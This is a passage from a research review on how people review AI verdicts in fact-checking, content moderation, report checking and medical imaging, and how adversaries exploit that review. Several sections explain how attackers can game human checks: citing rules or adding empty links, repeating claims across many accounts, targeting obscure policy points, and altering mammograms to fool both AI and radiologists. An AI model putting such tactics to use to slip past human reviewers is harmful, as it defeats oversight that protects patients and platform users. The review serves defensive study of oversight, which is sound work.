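| People decide everything | One of three rounded probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest | No prediction for the individual statement | 74.7% |
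| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

The best division of work let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and left the remaining statements to people. Showing people the AI's probability for those statements made no significant difference. People were useful because they judged the uncertain statements better than the AI did, even without its help.

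People have less to contribute when the model is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues predict that the best division of statements between people and Sol would give people only 13.9% of them and would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point over Sol alone. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

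The AI made ordinary errors in this experiment, and the best division of cases between it and people depends on its probabilities staying calibrated. If a propagandist found a kind of false claim that the AI rates 95% likely to be true, no person would see those claims under this division. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate the AI when the data shift slowly, but an attacker can change what he posts overnight. Sending confident cases to people might catch some of the false claims, since people do overrule a confident AI, but they would check with less care than usual. When the AI rated a statement less than 25% likely to be true, seeing that probability made people's own information less accurate, by an estimated 2.7 percentage points.

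### Accepting a wrong answer

An LLM can also give reasons for its judgement, and the reasons can persuade people of something false. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an early version of ChatGPT. The study recruited 80 people through Prolific and gave each 20 claims to judge. The claims were adversarial, since they came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool other people, but they weren't aimed at an AI. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw Wikipedia passages, or a paragraph in which ChatGPT judged the claim true or false and explained why.

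| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, ChatGPT's explanations seemed as good as the passages, and people who read them needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, its readers judged the claim correctly less than half the time. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they apparently did not notice anything wrong. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even though the quotation or the reasoning was sometimes wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

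Si and colleagues also tried showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. People then accepted fewer wrong answers, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the passages.

There were only 16 people in each group, so the 35% comes from roughly 70 judgements. The model is also long out of date. A current one would make fewer mistakes, but they could well be harder to spot. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

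In their own experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people also accept wrong suggestions that come with no explanation. They had 2,784 people from Prolific check greenhouse-gas figures in company reports, a task closer to data entry than to moderation. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure presented as correct "according to the AI", and marked the figure right or wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors.

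Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy did not suffer (68%, against 66% for the others). That may be acceptable when errors are accidental, but an attacker benefits from every missed error and isn't hurt when reviewers reject fewer correct figures. A moderation tool would create the same incentive to agree if it asked for a policy and a written reason only when the moderator disagreed with the AI.

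A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed it favourably missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain the difference, but the difference remained after they allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. A bonus for the most accurate 10% and a run of three wrong figures at the start might each have made people more careful, but neither had a clear effect.

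People caught 82% of errors in which digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that required applying the rules about which emissions count. Beck and colleagues warn that such checking may favour companies that report their emissions in unclear or misleading ways. Moderation could similarly favour users who know the policy well enough to write posts that break it only on a fine point. Every participant saw the AI's suggestions, so it is unclear how much those suggestions contributed to the missed errors. Some of the tables would have been hard for anyone without training.

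### What the author of a post can add

The author of a post can also influence the moderator directly, whatever the AI's verdict. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site for local businesses such as restaurants and hotels. The merchant usually has more resources and knows the platform's rules better. The researchers recruited 50 users of such platforms online, none of them selected for experience as a moderator. Each read 70 disputes and said which side was more credible. Half also saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written it from the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's volunteer reviewers, so it was of good quality.

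In most of the disputes, the researchers had added something to one side's statement without changing the facts. The additions were claims that the platform's rules supported that side, threats, offers of compensation, technical jargon, irrelevant padding, and links with nothing behind them. Without AI suggestions, all of these except the empty links made people significantly more likely to support the merchant, often even when the addition was in the customer's statement. For example, people saw padding as detail when it came from a merchant, but as emotional or beside the point when it came from a customer.

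The suggestions weakened the effects of threats, compensation, jargon and padding. Participants said the suggestions directed them to the main points of the dispute. But the suggestions strengthened the effect of cited rules, raising support for merchants by 8.3 percentage points compared with no AI. Empty links also began to sway people. One participant found links more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although no AI had verified anything.

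A merchant could easily exploit this misunderstanding by adding a link or mentioning a rule, because a moderator who sees an AI's verdict beside it may assume that the AI has checked it. But the experiment had only 25 people in each group and compared ten kinds of addition, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It also did not test bad suggestions, which could do more harm. Li and colleagues cite research in which deceptive explanations from LLMs increased people's trust in fake news more than honest explanations did.

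Repeating a claim is another way to influence a moderator. People tend to judge a statement more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lin and colleagues tested this on 199 professional moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, at TaskUs, which moderates content for large technology firms. The moderators first rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. Half of the headlines were false.

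The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as accurate, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a rise of 3.2 percentage points (7.1% in relative terms). The rise was about as large for false headlines as for true ones. Members of the public in the two countries showed effects of similar size, so professional experience evidently did not make the moderators immune to repetition.

The effect disappeared when people thought about accuracy from the start. In a second experiment with 239 other TaskUs moderators, some rated how accurate the first 16 headlines were, while others rated how interesting they were. As before, those who rated interest found repeated false headlines more believable than new ones, but those who rated accuracy did not. Larger experiments with 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines gave the same result.

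A shift of three points is small, but it came from a single earlier viewing, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the effect grows with further exposure. An adversary can increase exposure by posting a claim from hundreds of accounts in slightly different words, which requires no knowledge of the AI. Even a well-functioning AI may help him, because moderators see the claim again each time it flags a copy for human review. Deleting the posts protects the platform's users, but the moderators have already read them. If a later version gets past the AI, the moderator who checks it may already find the claim familiar and be readier to agree with the verdict. Lin and colleagues did not test this last step, since their moderators saw no verdicts.

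Asking moderators about accuracy takes little effort, but their job usually doesn't require them to judge it. A moderator deciding whether a post is spam or harassment may read a false claim in it without considering whether it is true. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest occasionally asking moderators to rate a post's accuracy, even when the decision does not depend on it. A general warning is probably not enough. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, telling people that some statements might be false did not significantly change the effect of repetition on belief, whereas cues about whether a particular statement was true did. An AI's verdict is such a cue, so a correct "false" label might protect the moderator who reads the claim, and a wrong "true" label might strengthen the effect of repetition.

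### When people defer and when they do not

People also give an AI's opinion more weight than a human one of equal quality, at least in some tasks. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked 87 students at Osaka University to estimate how much of each of 30 news articles a person had written and how much an early language model had generated. After giving an estimate, students saw one from ChatGPT or from another student and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far they moved:

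Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A student who first said 40%, saw advice of 80% and settled on 60% would have given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, students gave advice from ChatGPT a weight of 0.59 and advice from other students a weight of 0.33, although the two sources were almost equally accurate (0.721 and 0.719 on a scale from 0 to 1).

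In further sessions in 2025, 133 other students gave linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's and 0.32 for earlier participants'. The linguists, whom the researchers had not paid for accuracy, were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT. The students could not see how accurate any source was, so they had to go by its reputation. If moderators do the same, a wrong AI verdict could outweigh a colleague's well-founded doubt.

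The same people can give an AI too little influence, as the fact-checkers did, and also accept too many of its errors, as in these results. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, and people who read its explanations were right on 74%. They would have done slightly better by always following it, but they still accepted about 65% of its wrong answers. At those rates, in 100 claims they would reject about ten right answers and correct about eight wrong ones. A team of moderators who are less accurate than their AI may therefore look too sceptical on average and still let most of its errors through.

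Whether people defer to an AI seems to depend largely on whether they have a view of their own. Agarwal and colleagues gave people only a probability and a search link, and many formed their own opinion and trusted it too much. The people who read ChatGPT's explanations had no search results to compare them with, and those who knew nothing about the topic had little reason to disagree. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in other ways. It fits the results on company reports, where people caught simple copying mistakes but missed errors they lacked the knowledge to recognise. People are also more likely to defer when disagreeing takes extra work or when they have a high opinion of AI.

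Professional moderators may neglect the AI for a different reason. In earlier work, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight but did not overrate their own information. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. If moderators resemble the radiologists, evidence of the AI's accuracy should help them more than evidence of their own mistakes.

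An adversary can exploit both habits. If the AI is likely to flag his post, he can use a familiar claim or cite a rule, which may give the moderator an opinion strong enough to overrule the AI. If the AI is likely to pass the post, he does better with an obscure subject or a fine point of policy, because the moderator will have no opinion on it and will probably accept the verdict.

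## What do clinicians do when the AI is confidently wrong?

A wrong AI verdict misleads many clinicians, even though they have years of training in the judgements they review, unlike the volunteers who checked headlines and company reports. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists. The most experienced group rated 82.3% of breast X-rays correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

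The AI errors in the main medical experiments were either ordinary mistakes by real software or wrong answers that researchers planted. Nobody had altered the images or records to mislead clinicians, so a careful clinician could usually find the right answer, which may not be possible with a tampered scan.

### Twelve wrong suggestions out of forty

Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from harmless to probably malignant and helps doctors decide what to do next. The screen showed a suggested category and a heatmap, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

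| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would see almost no difference between a novice and a radiologist with 15 years' experience. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can lead to needless tests. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway novices but was surprised that they affected experts, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

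The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a good reason to trust the system. If a radiologist initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after seeing ten right suggestions in a row, she should put the chance that the next one is right at (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92%. Only 70% of the later suggestions were right. A system with that accuracy would get its first ten right less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so the opening run was unrepresentative. Dratsch and colleagues did not test a group without that run, so it is unclear how much it affected the results.

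The errors that followed could have corrected the radiologists' impression, but people may keep relying on a system even after their opinion of it drops. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice, only one of which deliberately introduced errors. That experiment was not about medicine, and it found that participants' reliance on the AI fell less than their stated trust in it.

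The mammography experiment also had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, so its figures compare accuracy after wrong advice with accuracy after right advice. If right advice raised the radiologists above their normal accuracy, part of the drop is the loss of that help. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than they were unaided.

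Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The high error rate would exaggerate the total harm in a real clinic, but not necessarily how often radiologists accept any one error, because people who see an error every three or four images have more chances to become suspicious than people who see one in several hundred.

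### Does experience protect a radiologist?

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable picture of experts. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed, on 20 brain scans. They read the scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. On ten of the scans, the software's actual output had wrongly marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. As in the mammography experiment, the researchers first showed the radiologists examples in which the AI was right, here five, partly to build trust.

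| Radiologists (three in each group) | Certain there was no aneurysm, without AI | Certain there was no aneurysm, with the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The novices also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false findings instead of 9. But with the software they found every real aneurysm, compared with 69% without it, and they took 164 seconds per scan instead of 228. The set contained no aneurysm that the software had missed, so the experiment did not test whether readers would catch one. Many readers were not worried about missed aneurysms, because they assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little.

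Two readers said they would feel obliged to follow up anything the AI marked, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. Some over-reliance therefore comes from wanting to avoid blame rather than from mistakenly believing the AI, so more training in reading scans would do little to change it.

Experience also made a large difference in an experiment on trainees. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. For each case, half the residents saw an estimate that fitted the findings and half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

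With misleading estimates, the ten residents in their first three years chose the right course in 45.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when the estimates were sound. On malignant cases, where misleading estimates made the risk look too low, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of the ten senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). The seniors' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5. The juniors' was 3, compared with 4 for sound estimates, so they noticed something was wrong, but many still followed the misleading estimates.

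Surprisingly, residents with four or five years of training resisted wrong advice better than radiologists with 15 years of experience. The most likely reason is that the AI's errors were easier for the residents to check. Their reports already described the signs of cancer in words, so anyone who knew the rules could see that a low risk estimate did not fit. Similarly, a neuroradiologist can trace a marked vessel through the scan and see that it is only a loop. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had to pick one exact category from the image, and a wrong suggestion may have looked nearly as plausible as the right one. They were also scored more strictly, because the residents' BI-RADS answers only had to fall into the right one of three broad groups.

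Sánchez similarly suggests that, with medical AI in general, clinicians can easily check a marked spot on an image, but checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it directly. If it is right, an attacker does best with errors that take a lot of effort to check, even when the reviewer is senior.

Clinicians may also lose expertise as they use the AI. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez describes, followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose centres introduced software that points out growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of this drop. But if the loss of skill is real, routine use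 of an AI weakens the skill that reviewers need when the AI is wrong.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

A cancer that software leaves unmarked on a scan is the medical equivalent of a wrong "benign" verdict on an email. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tested how such misses affect ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed a cancer in 14 cases. In those cases, median sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader found, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

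False marks did not make readers more likely to flag healthy cases. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. In one example, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when unaided, but only two did so after the tool placed three marks on the images. Those marks had low scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which readers may well have found reassuring.

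Cameras tracked where the readers looked. On cancers the tool had missed, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with the AI. These changes are small compared with the 32-percentage-point drop in sensitivity, so some readers presumably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it. That would be persuasion rather than skimming, a distinction Bono's phishing trial could not make. However, if the rates describe the whole image, they could hide a larger change at the tumour itself. The experiment was also small, and the AI session always came second.

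Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied the same problem with more images but only three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper. The radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and later with it. The AI led them to miss 39 cancers that they had found without it and to find 16 that they had missed. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%.

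After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists dropped a suspicion 168 times and raised a new one only 6 times. They were right to drop 111 of those suspicions, but the other 57 involved women with cancer. They most often dropped suspicions about subtle signs. Each mammogram had two separate readings, and two of the radiologists shared the first. In that reading, they dropped 29% of their suspicions about distorted tissue but only 8% of those about calcium deposits, which are easier to see.

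In ordinary screening, these changes would almost always be right. If 6 women in 1,000 had cancer and the radiologists dropped suspicions at the same rates, only about one change in 300 would be a mistake. As with the email filter's "benign" verdicts, radiologists would learn from experience to defer to the AI.

### Good advice that goes unused

Radiologists can also underuse an AI that is right. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, they rated about a fifth of the mammograms wrongly even though the correct answer was on the screen. Agarwal and colleagues measured this problem more fully in an earlier experiment with more than 225 radiologists and an AI trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, told Krass (2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that the AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, but that seeing its predictions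 did not improve their accuracy on average.

The radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's predictions. They became more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly when it was confident that the patient did not have the condition. But they became less accurate when it was uncertain. Moehring attributes this to the radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

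A made-up case shows the harm in the second mistake. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 50%. The shadow raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent applies that factor twice and gets odds of 9:1, or 90%. But if both readings rest on the same shadow, the AI has added no information and the chance is still 50%. An altered image would make this double counting more dangerous, because one alteration could mislead both the radiologist and the AI.

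Physicians have also failed to benefit from a language model that outperformed them. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck with their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

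Some AI systems improve results in routine care. In Sweden's MASAI trial, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. Software that misleads readers when it is wrong can still benefit patients overall, as long as its errors are rare.

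### Wrong advice from a language model

In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. They reasoned less accurately than the other half. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, so the course did not fully protect them from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

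In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Fu and Hanaki likewise found that students gave ChatGPT and linguists similar weight. Labeling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to make physicians much more careful.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit, and having the model reason further did not restore it, so asking a model to reconsider may be a poor way to check its answer.

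Most randomised trials of AI advice to clinicians have used written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. One exception, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot with real patients who were about to see a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, which they took as evidence that physicians were not copying its assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians usually reached the same conclusions, and the comparison does not show what physicians would do with a wrong assessment.

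### Sorting patients by urgency

There is much less evidence on triage (deciding who needs attention first) than on reading images. Several studies measure whether an AI speeds up treatment or names the right disease, but not how often a nurse or doctor corrects a wrong urgency rating. In emergency medicine, warnings about trusting language models too much come largely from opinion pieces and surveys, according to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*.

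Correct AI alerts can speed up treatment, as in a trial at four stroke centres that Sánchez describes. Software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the team through a group message. Among 243 treated patients, clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner. The trial measured delays among patients who had the treatment, so it provides little evidence about those whose blockages both the software and the doctors missed.

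Hospitals can also use an alert system for years without knowing how much it misses. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply that about 6.6% of all patients had sepsis, compared with about 5.4% of patients without an alert. Not getting an alert was therefore almost no reassurance, but a doctor seeing one patient at a time could hardly have discovered this.

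Sorting also changes how reviewers judge the cases they receive. The radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did not know the share of cancers in their set. Without AI, they found 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. The radiologists who originally read the same images, among thousands of mostly healthy ones, had found 61% and cleared 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that radiologists gradually sense how common cancer is and adjust their threshold. The comparison is not exact, because the original radiologists also had information about biopsies and symptoms.

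An AI that sends suspicious scans to one list and routine scans to another would create such a difference by design. If it wrongly put a cancer on the routine list, the reader would have seen almost nothing but healthy scans and would expect another. To catch the error, the reader would have to overcome both the AI's rating and the habits formed by reading that list.

In some screening, no clinician reviews the AI's verdict. Sánchez cites a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI looked for eye damage without a specialist checking its readings. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it. As with automatically closed emails, a missed case comes to light only if a later examination or new symptoms reveal it.

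Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency department patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. This comparison doesn't show how well physicians would do when reviewing the model's diagnoses.

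### The cost of overruling a better diagnostician

The gap was much wider in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could use textbooks and the internet got 36% right, and those who couldn't got 22%. On cases from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

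*의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"; Park, 2026), a Korean news report, relays the technology site TechCrunch's point that the physicians were generalists, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. But generalists often see a patient first, and for them a disagreement with such a system is strong evidence that they have made a mistake. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess have begun a study with real patients.

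A physician who matches the 36% and reviews 100 of the hard cases would get 36 right if she always kept her own diagnosis and 83 right if she always accepted the AI's. If her errors and the AI's were independent, overruling the AI whenever they disagreed would correct about 6 diagnoses (0.17 × 0.36) and lose about 53 (0.83 × 0.64), or nearly nine lost for each one corrected. In the emergency cases, the ratio would be between four and five to one. She should therefore overrule the AI only when she has a specific reason to think this verdict is wrong, not merely because her own diagnosis differs.

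This advice is sound for ordinary errors, but it also protects an attacker. Suppose someone tampers with a share *t* of the hard cases so that the AI is always wrong about them, while the physician's accuracy stays the same.

Accuracy if she accepts every verdict = 0.83 × (1 − *t*)

Accuracy if she keeps her own diagnosis every time = 0.36

Accepting every verdict remains the better policy until *t*, the share of cases that are attacks, passes 57%. Even at 50%, a physician who could not tell which cases were attacks would do best to accept every verdict, and every attack would succeed. If a wrong diagnosis on a tampered case did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold would fall to about 12%, which is probably still far above the rate of tampering in any hospital. General scepticism therefore causes more harm than it prevents when the AI is this much better than its reviewer,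 who can stop attacks only by recognising them one at a time.

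## Can a reviewer notice an input built to deceive?

In one experiment, radiologists who did not suspect tampering accepted almost every altered lung scan. In other studies, radiologists were looking for fakes, but most still missed many and called some genuine images fake. These studies used inputs made or altered to look real, whereas the earlier sections covered ordinary and planted AI errors. How useful a human check is against such an input depends on whether it deceives the AI, the reviewer or both.

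### Deceiving the AI, the reviewer or both

Some inputs mislead only the AI. A respelled slur may pass a platform's filter, but a moderator can still read it. The same can happen with medical images, because an AI may use different parts of the image from a radiologist. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) showed ten radiologists and several neural networks mammograms from 720 examinations, blurred to varying degrees. On soft-tissue tumours, the blur made the networks worse but had no effect on the radiologists. The networks had relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. Changing only that detail could plausibly flip the AI's verdict while leaving the tumour visible to a radiologist.

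Other inputs mislead only the reviewer. An email may look ordinary to an analyst while the AI filter detects a dangerous web address in it. The filter's verdict is then right, and the attack succeeds only if the analyst overrules it.

An input can also mislead both the reviewer and the AI. A phishing email with a plausible sender may do this. If someone edits a tumour out of a scan, the scan shows healthy tissue to any reader, human or machine.

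These categories overlap somewhat. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably guess how a machine would misread many such images, though its authors doubted this would hold for tiny changes spread across every pixel. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) studied images that also misled people who had little time to look, as moderators often do. It noted that images built to fool many different AI models sometimes also look more meaningful to people.

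### When the second check shares the first one's errors

A human check is worth most when the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, as they should be for inputs that mislead only the AI. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a formula for a mammogram reader and a detection tool that each look for signs of cancer:

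Share missed by both = (AI's miss rate × reader's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the errors are independent, and positive if cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for the reader too.

Suppose an AI misses 100 of 1,000 malicious items and a reviewer working without the AI would miss 200. The table shows how many get past both.

| Relation between their errors | Missed by both | Share of the AI's misses that the reviewer catches |
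|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 80% |
| Correlation of 0.41 | 69 | 31% |
| Everything that deceives the AI also deceives the reviewer | 100 | 0% |

In the middle row, the covariance is 0.41 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.049, which adds 49 items to the 20. The AI and the reviewer are each as accurate as before, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

The correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, in which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people online on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority judgement was right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on about 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Sonnet's errors were more strongly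 correlated with those of another AI model, Gemini, at 0.60, so a second AI would have been a weaker check than a person.

Showing people the AI's suggestions seems to increase the overlap. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% when they chose from a list of its candidate answers. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not prove the suggestions caused the drop. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who sees the verdict first is a weaker second check than her unaided accuracy implies.

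People may fail to account for this overlap, as the radiologists did when they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models people who make this mistake and finds that greater overlap narrows the range of AI accuracy in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

The overlap also affects which AI errors are most worth fixing. In a made-up example by Strigini and colleagues, the reader and tool together miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the tool's misses tenfold on easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers usually find those cancers anyway. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%. By the same reasoning, a company defending against phishing should concentrate on the emails its analysts find convincing.

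### Altered mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested mammograms altered to mislead both an AI and a radiologist. Software added signs of cancer to healthy images and removed them from cancerous ones. The AI had classified 363 of the 438 original images correctly, and the altered versions of 251 of these (69.1%) fooled it. Removing signs of cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding them worked on 209 of 319. In a sense, the AI classified these images correctly, since its output matched what they now appeared to show.

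Five specialists in breast imaging then took part in five sessions:

1. They looked at 100 genuine mammograms, knowing they were genuine, to get used to the reduced resolution.
2. They judged whether each of another 100 mammograms was real. All of them were, but nobody had told the radiologists so.
3. They judged 436 mammograms, half of them altered.
4. They studied 100 training examples, each showing an original, its altered version and an image of the difference between the two.
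5. They judged 440 new mammograms, half of them altered.

In the second session, three of the five radiologists called at least 40% of the genuine images fake. Just being asked the question apparently made them suspicious. The table compares the third session, before the training, with the fifth, after it.

| Radiologist's experience | Altered images recognised: before | After | Genuine images recognised: before | After |
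|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

Average accuracy over all the images was 64% both before and after the training. Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly became better at telling altered images from genuine ones. The one with 13 years mostly became more suspicious, catching 14 percentage points more of the altered images but accepting 16 points fewer of the genuine ones. The newest radiologist recognised far fewer altered images than before. Zhou and colleagues still conclude that the training showed promise, particularly for more experienced readers. The training was minimal and didn't explain what to look for, so a better course might do more.

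Taking more time did not obviously help either. The two radiologists who spent longest on the third and fifth sessions were less accurate than the other three.

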